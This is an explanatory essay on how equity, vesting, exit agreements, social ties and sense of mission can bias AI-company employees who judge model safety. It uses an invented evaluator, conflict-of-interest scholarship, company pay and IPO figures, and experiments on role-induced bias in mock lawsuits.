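# How incentives inside a company affect its employees' fitness to judge safety

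## What a safety judgement is and why the judge's incentives count

A safety judgement is a conclusion, which an AI company then acts on, about how dangerous a system is or whether the company may train, use or release it. A risk evaluator is anyone, inside or outside the company, whose job includes making these judgements. Evaluators employed by the company usually have a personal stake in the answer, such as company shares or a possible promotion. People in medicine have debated for decades how much such a stake should reduce others' trust in a professional's judgement, and the same question now arises for AI companies.

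Ruth, an invented evaluator, works for a company that has trained a new model and wants to release it in three weeks. Her team has to find out whether the model could give serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. They start with a capability test, in which they switch off the model's ordinary refusals, ask it sixty laboratory questions and compare its answers with those of working biologists. Ruth then uses the score to help rate the risk, which depends on what strangers could do with the model over many months as well as on how it answered sixty questions. She therefore has to judge whether the questions were the right ones, whether her testers got the best answers the model could give, and how well the safeguards will hold once people start attacking them. Finally, management asks her whether the company may release the model, and she has to say whether the remaining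 danger is small enough.

Ruth can err by judging a safe system dangerous (a false alarm) or a dangerous system safe (a missed danger). After a false alarm, the company loses sales and its customers lose a useful product, but most of the harm from a missed danger would fall on people who have never heard of her.

Part of Ruth's pay is equity, meaning shares or share options in her employer, which rise and fall in value with the company. The equity becomes hers over four years, on a timetable called a vesting schedule. Two years have passed, and if she left tomorrow she would forfeit half the equity.

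### Why outsiders take the answer on trust

To check Ruth's rating, an outsider would need the model without its safeguards, the test questions, the transcripts of the answers and time to read them. Her employer holds all of these. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe this as normal in the field. Developers hold the data, logs and model access that evaluation requires, so they largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and which results the public sees. Outside evaluators work mostly at a company's invitation or for hire, and they have had limited access to model details and very short deadlines. In September 2026 two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies with access like an employee's. Kalkar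 and colleagues already see tension over what those evaluators may publish.

Judging safety takes expertise as well as access to the evidence. In *Experts*, a philosophical study of how laypeople can choose between rival experts, Goldman (2001) calls a statement esoteric when a layperson cannot check whether it is true and exoteric when a layperson can. Much of what an expert relies on is esoteric, and laypeople also struggle to tell how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. A legislator who was given Ruth's transcripts still could not tell whether the model's advice on growing a virus was any good, and a university virologist who could tell does not have the transcripts.

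Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to assess experts: the arguments the experts offer, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to assess them (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He thinks track records may be the best evidence, because laypeople can sometimes check a claim later that only experts can assess now. Few people can work out today whether a solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that date will be able to see whether it happens.

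Safety judgements can seldom be checked that way. If Ruth's company withholds the model, nobody may ever learn whether her alarm was false. If the company releases it and nothing happens, the model may have been safe or the public may have been lucky. The clearest test of her judgement would be a disaster caused by a danger she had missed, and that would come too late to prevent the harm. Evidence about a judge's interests therefore matters more here than in weather forecasting, and Goldman observes that it is often among the easier kinds of evidence for a novice to get.

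### What a conflict of interest is

Later rules in medicine drew heavily on the political philosopher Dennis Thompson's definition of a conflict of interest. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, Thompson (1993) defined it as a set of conditions in which a professional's judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare, "tends to be unduly influenced" by a secondary one, such as money (quoted in Krimsky 2018). The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of the US Institute of Medicine's 2009 report on the subject, made a small but useful change by defining it as circumstances that create a *risk* of undue influence, on actions as well as judgements. In *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, Thompson (2009) requires a substantial risk that people reasonably believe to exist, based on past experience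 of similar cases.

In Ruth's case, the primary interest is public safety. Her secondary interests include her equity, her career and her standing with colleagues. The National Academies committee regards most secondary interests as legitimate and even desirable within limits, but objectionable when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. Rules focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate; the committee does not consider it more corrupting than ambition or friendship.

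A divided loyalty can be what the committee calls a conflict of obligation. Suppose the new model would also help hospitals find dangerous drug interactions, and Ruth hesitates because a delay would lead to deaths too. Both considerations are part of her duty to the public, and nobody can say in advance which should take priority. Her shares, however, create a conflict of interest, because she knows before reading any transcripts that public safety should come before their value.

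Ruth has a conflict of interest under this definition even if her situation never affects her. The National Academies committee calls the finding of a conflict "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional". Thompson insists that a conflict exists even when the secondary interest has no influence. If that interest does distort a decision, he says, something else has happened, perhaps negligence or misconduct. He dislikes the phrase "appearance of a conflict" because it suggests that a conflict becomes real only when somebody yields to the secondary interest.

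If Ruth believed the model was dangerous and signed the release anyway, she would be lying. The more common worry is motivated reasoning, which means reaching a convenient conclusion by weighing the evidence in a biased way, usually without noticing. Imagine that the capability test returns an alarming score. Ruth suspects a bug in the scoring and finds one, and the corrected score is lower. Checking was good practice, but she might not have looked if the first score had been reassuring, and a bug that made the score too low would then have survived. She could be honest at every step and still have this bias. Thompson points out that decision makers do not always fully know their own motives, which is one reason a sincere assurance of impartiality is weak evidence of it.

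Conflicts of interest also vary in severity, which Thompson and the National Academies committee assess by asking how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Likelihood rises with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the professional's discretion. For example, a lead investigator who chooses the end points and the statistics has much more discretion than a laboratory technician following a fixed protocol. Harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent reviews it. Ruth has a lot of discretion because methods for evaluating AI are, as Kalkar and colleagues put it, still maturing, and where no standard protocol exists the evaluator has to make many of the choices herself.

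### What fitness to judge consists of

Whether Ruth is fit to judge the model depends on what she knows, how well she can use it, and whether she is free to reach either answer. The first two conditions come from Goldman's definition of an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field and can apply them to new questions. Ruth knows how her company trained the model and which earlier tests gave misleading results. Her skill shows when the model does something nobody has written a test for.

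That definition leaves out the freedom to reach either answer, which even a superb expert can lack. Ruth has this freedom if she would call the model dangerous as readily as she would call it safe, given evidence that warranted the answer. She can lose it through motivated reasoning while she weighs the evidence, or afterwards, if she privately concludes that the model is dangerous but softens the memo, and the public would see the same result in either case.

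Psychologists often divide trust along similar lines. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) uses the categories of ability, benevolence and integrity, meaning that the trusted person can do the job, wants to do it and keeps to acceptable moral principles. Freedom to reach either answer is narrower than benevolence or integrity. A kind and honest evaluator may still lack it, so praise for the character of a company's safety staff, even if deserved, does not answer the worry about their incentives.

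### The argument in premises

The case for letting incentives count can now be put in four premises and a conclusion.

1. People outside the company have to take its safety judgements partly on trust.
2. The employee who makes the judgement stands to gain by one answer, usually "safe", and to lose by the other.
3. Gains of this kind shift professional judgements, often without the professional noticing.
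4. Where something shifts judgements of a certain kind, trust in such a judgement should depend on whether that thing is present and how strong it is.
5. Therefore, trust in an employee's safety judgement should depend partly on the employee's incentives.

The premise about gains is a claim about how companies pay and promote people, and it could be false of a particular employee. Scholl (2024), in *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, observed that nearly all staff at AI companies, including those who decide whether models are safe, receive much of their pay in equity. But a release that ended in disaster could ruin Ruth's shares along with everything else, so her incentives do not all point one way. The premise about shifted judgement is also empirical, and rests on experiments and on comparisons such as one that Goldman cites from cancer research, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored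 reports on new drugs reached unfavourable conclusions against 5% of company-sponsored ones. (Companies may have picked better drugs to study, so not all of that gap need be bias.)

An example with invented figures shows why the fourth premise, the philosophical one, holds. Suppose one in five models at this stage is dangerous, and an evaluator with nothing at stake misses 10% of the dangerous models and raises a false alarm over 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models she passes 740, of which 20 are dangerous, so a model she calls safe has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous. Now suppose she has a stake in release that raises her missed dangers to 30% and cuts her false alarms to 5%. She passes 820 models, of which 60 are dangerous, and the chance rises to 7.3%. It rises because the stake triples the share of dangerous models she passes, from 10% to 30%, but increases the share of safe models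 she passes only from 90% to 95%. Whenever pressure raises her pass rate for dangerous models by a larger factor than her pass rate for safe ones, her verdict of "safe" becomes weaker evidence of safety.

In the same example, the evaluator's stake makes her alarm more credible. When she calls a model dangerous, it is dangerous 69% of the time if she has no stake and 78% of the time if she has one. A blanket rule of distrusting employees would therefore be a mistake, because the incentive changes how informative each answer is but leaves both informative.

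The argument in premises does not establish how much to discount Ruth's judgement. The discount could be so small that her inside knowledge outweighs it.

### The ad hominem objection

Many people will feel that it is unfair to answer Ruth's reasons by asking about her shares. Logic textbooks call this an ad hominem. *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, a paper that disputes the textbook view, sets out the standard classification. An ad hominem attacks the person instead of the argument, and its circumstantial variety alleges that a self-interested motive or a dogmatic bias lies behind the person's position. The textbooks call it a fallacy because they consider the motive irrelevant to the merits of the position. The closely related genetic fallacy is judging a claim by where it came from.

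There has been a heated dispute in medicine over conflicts of interest. Rothman (1993) likened concern about them to McCarthyism in his title, *Conflict of interest. The new McCarthyism in science*. In 2015 the cardiologist Lisa Rosenbaum published three essays in the *New England Journal of Medicine* criticising what she saw as prejudice against researchers with industry ties. According to The New Republic's summary, she argued that a conflict of interest does not necessarily mean a researcher is biased, and that the prejudice slows research by discouraging people from working with companies.

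Rosenbaum is right that a conflict of interest does not establish bias, and her opponents need not deny it. Steinbrook, Kassirer and Angell, three former editors of the journal that had published her, replied in *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals* (2015) that neither editors nor readers can tell which conflicted authors are biased. That reply works only if readers are relying on the author, so an answer to the ad hominem objection has to show that they are.

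A reader can check an argument's premises and steps, and if they hold up, it doesn't matter who wrote them or why. But testimony asks the hearer to believe something because the speaker is in a position to know it, so facts about the speaker are part of the evidence. Goldman describes someone sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed, listening to a person nearby describe the make and colour of each passing car. He has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. He then loses that reason, though nobody has refuted any of the descriptions or accused the speaker of anything. A stake in the answer is a much milder handicap than a blindfold, but it also weakens the testimony "I looked, and it is safe", without proving that the model is dangerous.

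The philosopher Douglas Walton, who studies persuasion, holds a compatible view. According to Scientific American, he thinks personal criticism is usually fallacious but can be legitimate when it bears on the point at issue. The *New England Journal of Medicine* once made a similar distinction in its rules. From 1984 it required researchers to disclose their ties to industry but still let them publish papers. From 1990 it barred people from writing editorials or reviews that discussed a company if they had any financial interest in that company or its competitors. Steinbrook and colleagues say the journal did this because such articles contain no primary data and rely exclusively on the author's judgement. Ruth's release recommendation is more like an editorial than a research paper.

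Thompson and the National Academies committee give two reasons not to judge a professional by the decision alone, as a defender of Ruth might propose. Most people affected by the decision cannot judge it, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. Both reasons apply fully to AI. Thompson and the committee add that people may not accept even sound decisions when secondary interests are prominent. Public confidence matters, so this is a reason to have rules about conflicts of interest, but it is no reason to think Ruth is mistaken and should not affect an estimate of her accuracy.

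The objection succeeds where checking is possible. Suppose Ruth's employer publishes the test questions, the transcripts, the scoring code and the model itself, and independent virologists rerun the test and get her score. Anyone who then rejects the score because Ruth owns shares commits the textbook fallacy. Most readers could not rerun the test themselves, but they would be trusting the virologists rather than Ruth. Goldman sets a similar limit. He argues that evidence of bias in one of two experts justifies preferring the other when the novice has no other basis for choosing.

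There is also good reason to fear that people discount claims from interested sources too much. Barnes and colleagues gave 439 college students a series of unfamiliar scientific claims, some followed by a sentence of criticism, and measured how far the criticism lowered their attitude to the claim on a six-point scale. Learning that the researcher was a paid consultant for the company concerned lowered it by 0.59 points. Learning that he had fabricated data in the study behind the claim lowered it by 0.70, and the difference was not statistically significant. Treating the two almost alike is hard to defend, since fabrication destroys the evidence and a consultancy only puts it in some doubt. Learning that his peers considered him sloppy had no reliable effect, even though sloppiness bears directly on skill. The students had only a sentence or two to go on, so readers with a full report might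 do better. But Yap, in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, argues that unconscious biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. A person who has just read about an evaluator's shares may therefore find it hard to read her transcripts fairly.

Most safety judgements mix argument with testimony, so we need to ask about the judge's incentives separately for each part. Ruth reports that the model answered 41 of the sixty questions correctly, and other specialists can recount if they have the transcripts. She says that the questions cover the hard steps in making a weapon, which specialists can dispute if they see the questions. She also says that her testers tried hard to draw out the model's best work, and outsiders must take her word for this unless they can run the model themselves. Her view that the remaining risk is small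 enough depends on all of these claims, and also on how much risk she thinks the public should bear. Publishing the questions and answers might help someone build the weapon, so the company can have an honest reason for withholding material that others would need to check Ruth's claims themselves.

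## Listing what an employee gains or loses by each answer

A list of incentives starts with one person and one decision. Ruth has to tell management whether the new model can be released in three weeks, and she can give at least three answers: it is safe enough, it is too dangerous, or she cannot tell yet. People tend to forget the third answer, which also stops the launch and, while the delay lasts, exposes her to most of the same losses as saying the model is too dangerous.

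The inventory lists what would happen to Ruth's money, career, freedom to speak, friendships and sense of purpose under each answer. It can leave out anything that stays the same whichever answer she gives, such as her salary, unless she could lose her job over one of the answers. Each remaining entry needs a note of what would have to happen first, because a loss that depends on several other people agreeing with her influences her less than one that follows automatically. A first draft for Ruth might look like this.

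| Stake | If she calls the model too dangerous | If she calls it safe enough | What would have to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Her shares may fall | Her shares keep their value, unless the release ends in disaster | Management delays the launch and investors notice |
| Career | Managers may remember who held up the launch; a government safety institute may think better of her | Managers find her easy to work with; a missed danger could finish her professionally | Somebody traces the decision to her |
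| Freedom to speak | If management overrules her, she may want to resign and warn the public | She has less to warn anyone about, unless she changes her mind | She leaves, and her exit terms restrict her |
| Friendships | Colleagues lose months of work | Friends who fear AI may think she has sold out | They learn what she advised |
| Purpose | She has done the job she joined to do, but a less careful rival may get ahead | The company keeps a lead that she believes it will use well | She believes that her company's success makes the world safer |

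Some of these entries work against others in the same column, and a list that left them out would be one-sided. The table doesn't show how large each gain or loss is, though, and money is the easiest to measure.

### Pay, vesting and share sales

Equity made up about two-thirds of pay at OpenAI's British subsidiary in 2025. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reported that the subsidiary employed an average of 110 people that year at a total cost of £258 million. BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year* puts salaries at £87 million and shares at £168 million, or roughly £800,000 in salary and £1.5 million in shares per person. These averages cover the whole office, not just its safety staff, and a few very large awards could account for much of them.

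Anthropic spends on a similar scale. Kabir (2026) reports in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that compensation cost the company an average of $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly $1.3 million a year.

Employees receive equity either as shares or as options, which let them buy shares later at a price fixed when the company grants the option. An employee who leaves forfeits any equity that has not vested, so leaving costs more if the share price has risen since the grant. Suppose a company promises a new employee $400,000 in shares over four years, and the price then rises tenfold. She now earns $1 million a year in shares by staying, instead of the $100,000 she agreed to when she joined. Employees call this arrangement golden handcuffs, and some stay longer than they think they should.

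Options can also magnify an employee's loss when the share price falls. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports from the company's filings that its employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average purchase price of $2.91. Anthropic first sold shares to the public at $83. At that price, someone who could buy at $2.91 would have made $80.09 a share, and a 5% fall in the share price would have taken away about 5% of that gain. A hypothetical recent hire with options at $75 would have made only $8 a share, and the same fall would have taken away more than half of it. An option that still has years to run is worth more than the immediate gain, so the real loss would be a smaller percentage of its value. The inventory should therefore record the purchase price of the options as well as the size of the holding.

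Even vested shares are hard to sell until a company lists on a stock exchange. Staff mostly have to wait for a tender, in which the company lets them sell shares to investors at a set price. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, put the amount OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out by June 2026 at 14 billion US dollars, though that total may include sales by investors.

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed the registration statement that US law requires before a company offers shares to the public, and trading began on November 19. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, reported an estimate that employees' holdings were worth $232 billion at the offering price, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 people. That mean is a poor guide to the typical employee. Cameron cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and 600 early ones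 held more than $100 million, so nearly half the staff held less than $10 million. Ruth's holding is worth $2 million, which would put her towards the bottom at Anthropic.

The listing also gave staff a timetable for selling their shares. Shareholders had signed lock-up agreements, promising not to sell for a period after the listing, and these expire in stages. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could sell up to 316 million shares on the first trading day, capped at 10% of what the group held under lock-up. Fore adds that another 35% of staff shares become eligible for sale after the company reports its 2026 results. More shares are released over the following year. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026)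 counts about 15.5 billion shares under lock-up in all, including those that holders of options and other awards have yet to receive.

The listing could weaken the financial pull over time, because an employee who sells shares has less money at stake in the next safety judgement. For now it has made the pull more visible. A private company's valuation changes every few months, when investors put in more money, but a listed company's staff can look up what their shares are worth on any trading day. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and, by MarketWatch's figures, at $88.30 on the second. A $2 million holding would have lost about $183,000 between the two closes. With swings of that size, an evaluator might hardly notice a 5% fall caused by her own report, or she might have got into the habit of checking the price during the working day.

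If Ruth's company were publicly traded, she could not legally avoid the loss by selling her shares after seeing an alarming score and before reporting it. US law forbids insiders to trade on important information that the company has not made public.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also sets out who has power over the company. A trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees are meant to be "financially disinterested". A special class of share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, and another gives other employees a vote on certain limited matters. Neither class pays its holders anything. The founders and employees do have a great deal of money at stake, however, and Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that together they can overrule the trust.

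### What an alarm would cost Ruth

Ruth's equity is worth $2 million. If her finding cuts the share price by 5%, she loses $100,000. If it halves the price, she loses $1 million. A delay to one model among several might cause the smaller drop, while the larger one would take something like evidence that the company's whole way of training models is unsafe. The more important her finding is, the more she loses, at least if investors agree that it is important.

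An employee who owns shares loses money by reporting a danger only if somebody acts on the finding. Suppose Ruth reports that the model is dangerous, but management files the report and launches anyway. Investors learn nothing new and get the launch they expected, so the share price doesn't change. It falls if management delays the model, or if the report leaks and frightens customers or regulators. If Ruth holds $2 million in shares, puts the chance of a delay at 60% and expects a delay to lower the price by 5%, her expected loss is $60,000. If she is sure that management will overrule her and keep the report private, her expected loss is close to zero. Evaluators who can stop a launch on their own therefore have the most financial reason to soften their findings, while those whom managers usually ignore have little.

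The size of the loss also depends on what investors expect. Say Ruth's equity would be worth $2 million if the model came out on time and $1.9 million if it did not, and investors think there is a 90% chance that it will. Her holding today is then worth $1.99 million. If management follows her advice, she gains $10,000 by answering "safe" and loses $90,000 by answering "dangerous". If investors had expected a delay, she would gain more from "safe" and lose less from "dangerous". The inventory should record the $100,000 gap between the two answers, because it is the same whatever investors expected.

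Ruth's shares also give her a reason to fear missing a danger, but they are a weak deterrent. Suppose a disaster would make her $2 million of shares worthless. Withholding the model would cost her $100,000 for certain, so on money alone she should prefer release unless the chance of disaster exceeds 5%. If withholding would halve the share price, she should prefer release unless the chance exceeds 50%. The public would presumably want the launch stopped at a far lower risk. Ruth's loss also cannot exceed $2 million, however many people die.

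Selling shares weakens the deterrent further. The share price reacts to a delay within days, but a disaster might come a year after release. If Ruth has sold her vested half by then, she has only $1 million left to lose. In the example with the 5% fall, that doubles the break-even chance of disaster to 10%.

Few evaluators would reason like this, and Ruth would be ashamed to. The figures measure the direction and size of her financial incentive, but not how far she gives in to it. They also omit the largest sum in her case, the million dollars of unvested equity she would forfeit if the company dismissed her. She would lose as much if the share price halved, but she would bear this loss alone. Even a small chance of dismissal therefore belongs in the inventory, because a 10% chance adds another $100,000 to the expected cost of raising an alarm.

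### Leaving and speaking

If management overrules Ruth, she can resign and, if the agreements she signed allow it, tell the public why. OpenAI's former exit terms are a well-known example of a company making departing employees risk losing money if they spoke out.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. An employee who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all her vested equity, which employees ordinarily keep when they leave. An employee with Ruth's holding would have lost $1 million in unvested equity by resigning, and would have risked her vested $1 million as well by speaking out.

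Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, left that spring and refused to sign. He expected to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. His refusal is evidence that such terms do not silence everybody, but it does little to show how many others they silenced, because agreements that people may not mention are hard to count.

After Piper's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it, except where the promise had been mutual. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from tenders, leaving them with shares they could not easily sell, but it soon relaxed those rules too. Altman's statement may well be true, but a threat can influence people for years without being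 carried out, and employees had to decide what to sign based on what the documents allowed.

Since January 2026, a California law has protected employees of large AI developers whose work includes assessing or managing critical safety risks. The company may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to deal with it. The law does not protect them if they tell a newspaper, and employees who resign still lose their unvested equity. Unvested equity and confidentiality duties therefore still belong in the column on freedom to speak. An evaluator who hopes to move to a government institute or an independent testing organisation should also list her shares in the company, since her next employer may distrust her for as long as she holds them.

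Some employees do resign and speak out. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026 and addressed a protest outside its headquarters on the day of the listing.

### Pulls that are not about money

Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks people at AI companies reason about safety research in an "extremely distorted" way, and he has listed how. Little on his list concerns pay. The first item is an incentive to work on things that make models more capable or that can go into a product. Another is an incentive not to think too hard about how a method that works now might eventually fail. For Ruth's team, that could mean spending the next month on a filter the company can ship with the model rather than finding out whether the filter would hold against a much more capable model.

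Gao also lists ways that employees' thinking changes. They come to see their company going faster and winning as good in itself, and he thinks Anthropic is especially bad about this. They trust what they can see over abstract arguments, though he thinks outsiders would benefit from doing this slightly more. They find it easy to justify their work by its tiny effect on something very big, which draws them away from more ambitious projects. They also overrate what insiders know and underrate work done elsewhere.

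Gao's evidence is that, in his experience, typical employees of these companies underestimate both how fast AI will improve and how alarmingly models will misbehave. He does not think this is a coincidence. But as someone replied, plenty of people outside the companies have also underestimated the pace of progress, so working inside one cannot explain that error. The mistakes about misbehaviour would be better evidence if anyone had compared insiders' forecasts with outsiders'. Readers also asked Gao for concrete examples, which his list of tendencies lacks. The list is somewhat more credible because he was criticising the kind of workplace that employs him, although he was addressing people who mostly agreed with him already.

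The item about overrating inside knowledge prompted a comparison with government secrets. Daniel Ellsberg, the analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, once warned Henry Kissinger that access to secret intelligence would soon make him stop listening to anyone who lacked it, because he would always be wondering what they would say if they knew what he knew. Ellsberg said it would take Kissinger two or three years to learn how often the secret material was incomplete or wrong. One participant in the discussion said that this matched their own experience exactly, and added that most employees of AI companies have worked there for less time than that.

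Gao added that the online community he was writing for, whose members worry a great deal about AI, has roughly the opposite distortions. He advised people to spend time in both places and correct for both. A critic warned that this advice can mislead, because anyone can look moderate by choosing which extremes to stand between. Gao said that the online community was much closer to sane, so he was not claiming a position midway between the two. Another participant suspected that he was right but saw no good way to prove it, because each side can accuse the other of bias, which leaves them arguing from their prior beliefs. Gao's remark means that a risk evaluator who has left an AI company for a campaign group needs a new list of what they gain or lose by each answer, since the group has incentives too.

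Friendships can also push an employee toward either answer. According to Nolan, most of Anthropic's early employees came from the community of people concerned with AI safety, and some prominent members of that community turned against the company in the months before the listing. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". An evaluator at Anthropic might lose some friends by delaying a model and others by approving it. The friends she sees every day probably influence her more, even if there are fewer of them.

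### How careful employees can make up a careless company

So far the inventory has dealt with one person at a time. The AI safety researcher Vojta Kovarik argues that a company can behave irresponsibly even if everyone in it is responsible. He observes that a company that cared only about money would regard the end of the world as no worse than bankruptcy, since either would put it out of business. It would choose, for example, a 5% chance of destroying the world over a 10% chance of going bankrupt. Hardly any employee would make that choice, so Kovarik asks how the company might make it anyway.

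An AI company can pay people to put up with what they dislike, as employers usually do. It can also hire people who do not worry about the danger, or who worry but do not like to speak up. This can happen without any manager intending it. Suppose that half of 1,000 qualified candidates consider AI a catastrophic risk, and that 80% of those refuse to work for a leading AI company, while only 20% of the others refuse. The company can then choose from 100 worried candidates and 400 unworried ones. If it hires from them at random, four-fifths of its staff will be unworried, even though the profession is evenly split. If most of the staff then said in a survey that the company's plans were safe, the result would depend a good deal on who had applied.

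Kovarik's next mechanism is a coordination problem among people who object. Ten engineers might all prefer to delay Ruth's model. If they all refused to work on the launch, it would have to wait. But if only one refuses, the company replaces her with somebody a little less skilled and launches a week late. She would give up her unvested equity for a one-week delay, so each of the ten keeps working and regrets it. Kovarik still advises people to refuse, because delays and weaker replacements do set the company back somewhat.

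Divided information can have the same effect without anyone having regrets. Ruth may know that the model gives useful advice on growing a virus when its refusals are off, while another team knows that attackers can get past the refusals in an afternoon. Ruth approves the launch because she assumes the safeguards will hold. The other team approves it because it assumes the model can't give dangerous advice. Both judgements are reasonable given what Ruth and the other team each know, but the release is still dangerous. Kovarik also imagines a team that understands the whole danger but has little contact with anyone else, and whose members leave before they have time to make friends.

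Kovarik thinks all of this can happen without a plot, because companies compete and habits that help them earn money tend to survive whether or not anyone chose them. He offers the mechanisms as proof that this is possible, but does not claim that they are the main forces at work in real AI companies.

Gao, who also took part in that discussion, agreed with some of it from his experience at OpenAI. He called selective hiring very real but attributed it largely to candidates, because many people who fear a catastrophe refuse to join. He said that many of those who do join find the work stressful and leave. He thought most of them had left because they were unhappy or felt sidelined, not because the company had dismissed them.

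Gao, however, saw no need to assume that discussing the danger was taboo. Most people treat their job as a job, he said, and nobody expects the average Amazon employee to have strong views on the future of delivery drones. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there, and people arriving from other technology companies had brought their old culture with them, forming what he called "little googletowns and amazontowns". One reader objected that OpenAI had not started out indifferent. In this reader's opinion, if people with strong views on safety stay away and those already inside feel sidelined, the company has in effect filtered them out. Gao and the reader could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to blame the company, but that disagreement makes no difference to how far its staff's judgement can be trusted.

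Another participant thought Kovarik had missed something at least as important. Many employees do not feel they are tolerating a risky plan, because they believe it makes the world safer. They reason that if their company failed, a less careful one would take its place, whereas a company that stays in front can lobby for good laws and show rivals that safety measures are affordable. The participant did not think this reasoning was obviously wrong, but found it worrying that so many people at so many companies believe it.

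The worry is reasonable, because if the staff of each company think theirs is the most responsible, at most one group can be right. Nearly all of them could be right that their company is better than the worst one, but that is a much weaker reason to move fast. Anthropic shows how sincerely people can hold the belief. Nolan reports that its founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and the company still says it wants to start "a race to the top on safety". Yet Mowshowitz interprets its registration statement to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, and that any slowdown has to be industry-wide.

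An evaluator who believes that the world is safer when her company wins has an unselfish reason to hope that the model is safe. Her shares give her a reason to hope for the same thing, so her sense of mission does not offset the financial incentive, even if she took the job to prevent a disaster. The founders' promises to give away 80% of their equity can make mission look like a counterweight to money, but she would still have the unselfish reason if she donated her shares. Motivated reasoning may even come more easily to her, because she can want the convenient answer without feeling greedy.

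Kovarik himself warns against taking this kind of explanation too far. When an investigation finds no sign of pressure on employees, a determined critic can always say the pressure must be more indirect. He compares the problem to detecting pay discrimination, where an employer may underpay women without a policy of doing so, but a suspicious investigator can also keep looking until something turns up. An entry in the inventory is therefore most useful when an outsider could find out that it is false. Anyone with access to Ruth's vesting schedule and exit contract can check their terms, but the claim that her colleagues would shun her for delaying the launch is a guess until someone finds out what happened to the last person who delayed one.

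## Estimating how far incentives bend professional judgement

Measuring how much Ruth's stakes change her answer requires comparing people who have a stake with similar people who don't. Some researchers have done this in experiments, by randomly assigning students, auditors and forensic psychologists to a side. Others have sorted published studies by who paid for them. The published studies cover far more real decisions than any experiment, but it is harder to tell what caused a difference between them.

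### Mock lawsuits

In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein studied why people in legal disputes often fail to settle, even though continuing the dispute costs both sides money. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment in which 98 business students played plaintiffs and defendants in a $100,000 claim over a road accident. Both sides read the same 27-page file and had half an hour to agree on a payment. Both paid legal fees for delay, and if they ran out of time, the defendant had to pay what a judge had already awarded after reading the same file. Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award and earned money or marks for a close guess.

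Roles were assigned at random and both sides guessed the same award, so unbiased plaintiffs and defendants would have made the same guess on average, even if both groups were wrong. Among the 26 pairs who received no further instructions, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants, a gap of about 70% of the judge's actual award of $30,560. About a third of these pairs never settled.

In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) attribute the bias to people evaluating information selectively. Their best evidence comes from a version of the experiment in which some students learned their side only after reading the file. Just 6% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 28% of pairs who knew their side from the start. Both groups had the same reasons to want a good result, so much of the bias must have entered while people were reading. Ruth is in the same position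 as the students who knew their side from the start, because she always knows who employs her before she opens a transcript.

Those students stood to gain from the lawsuit, but being assigned a side can bias people even when they have nothing to gain. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reports a classroom exercise in which 391 students at two leading American law schools argued a real insider-trading case. They worked in groups of three, with one speaking for the government, one for the defendant and one acting as the judge. When asked afterwards who would win in the Supreme Court, more than 50% of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those who had argued for the defendant. The student judges fell in between. Most of the students had known their role for 40 minutes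 or less.

In *Role Induced Bias in Court* (2010), Glöckner and Engel report that the same kind of bias persists after the role ends. People who had acted as prosecutor or defence counsel still leaned towards their old side when they predicted the court's ruling, even though they expected a substantial payment for getting it right. Because the bias persists when people no longer have a reason to want either answer, Spamann avoids calling it motivated reasoning. He thinks people may build a coherent story around the side they start from. The distinction matters little to someone relying on Ruth's rating today, but a good deal to anyone who hopes to remove her bias by taking away her shares.

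### Auditors and advisers

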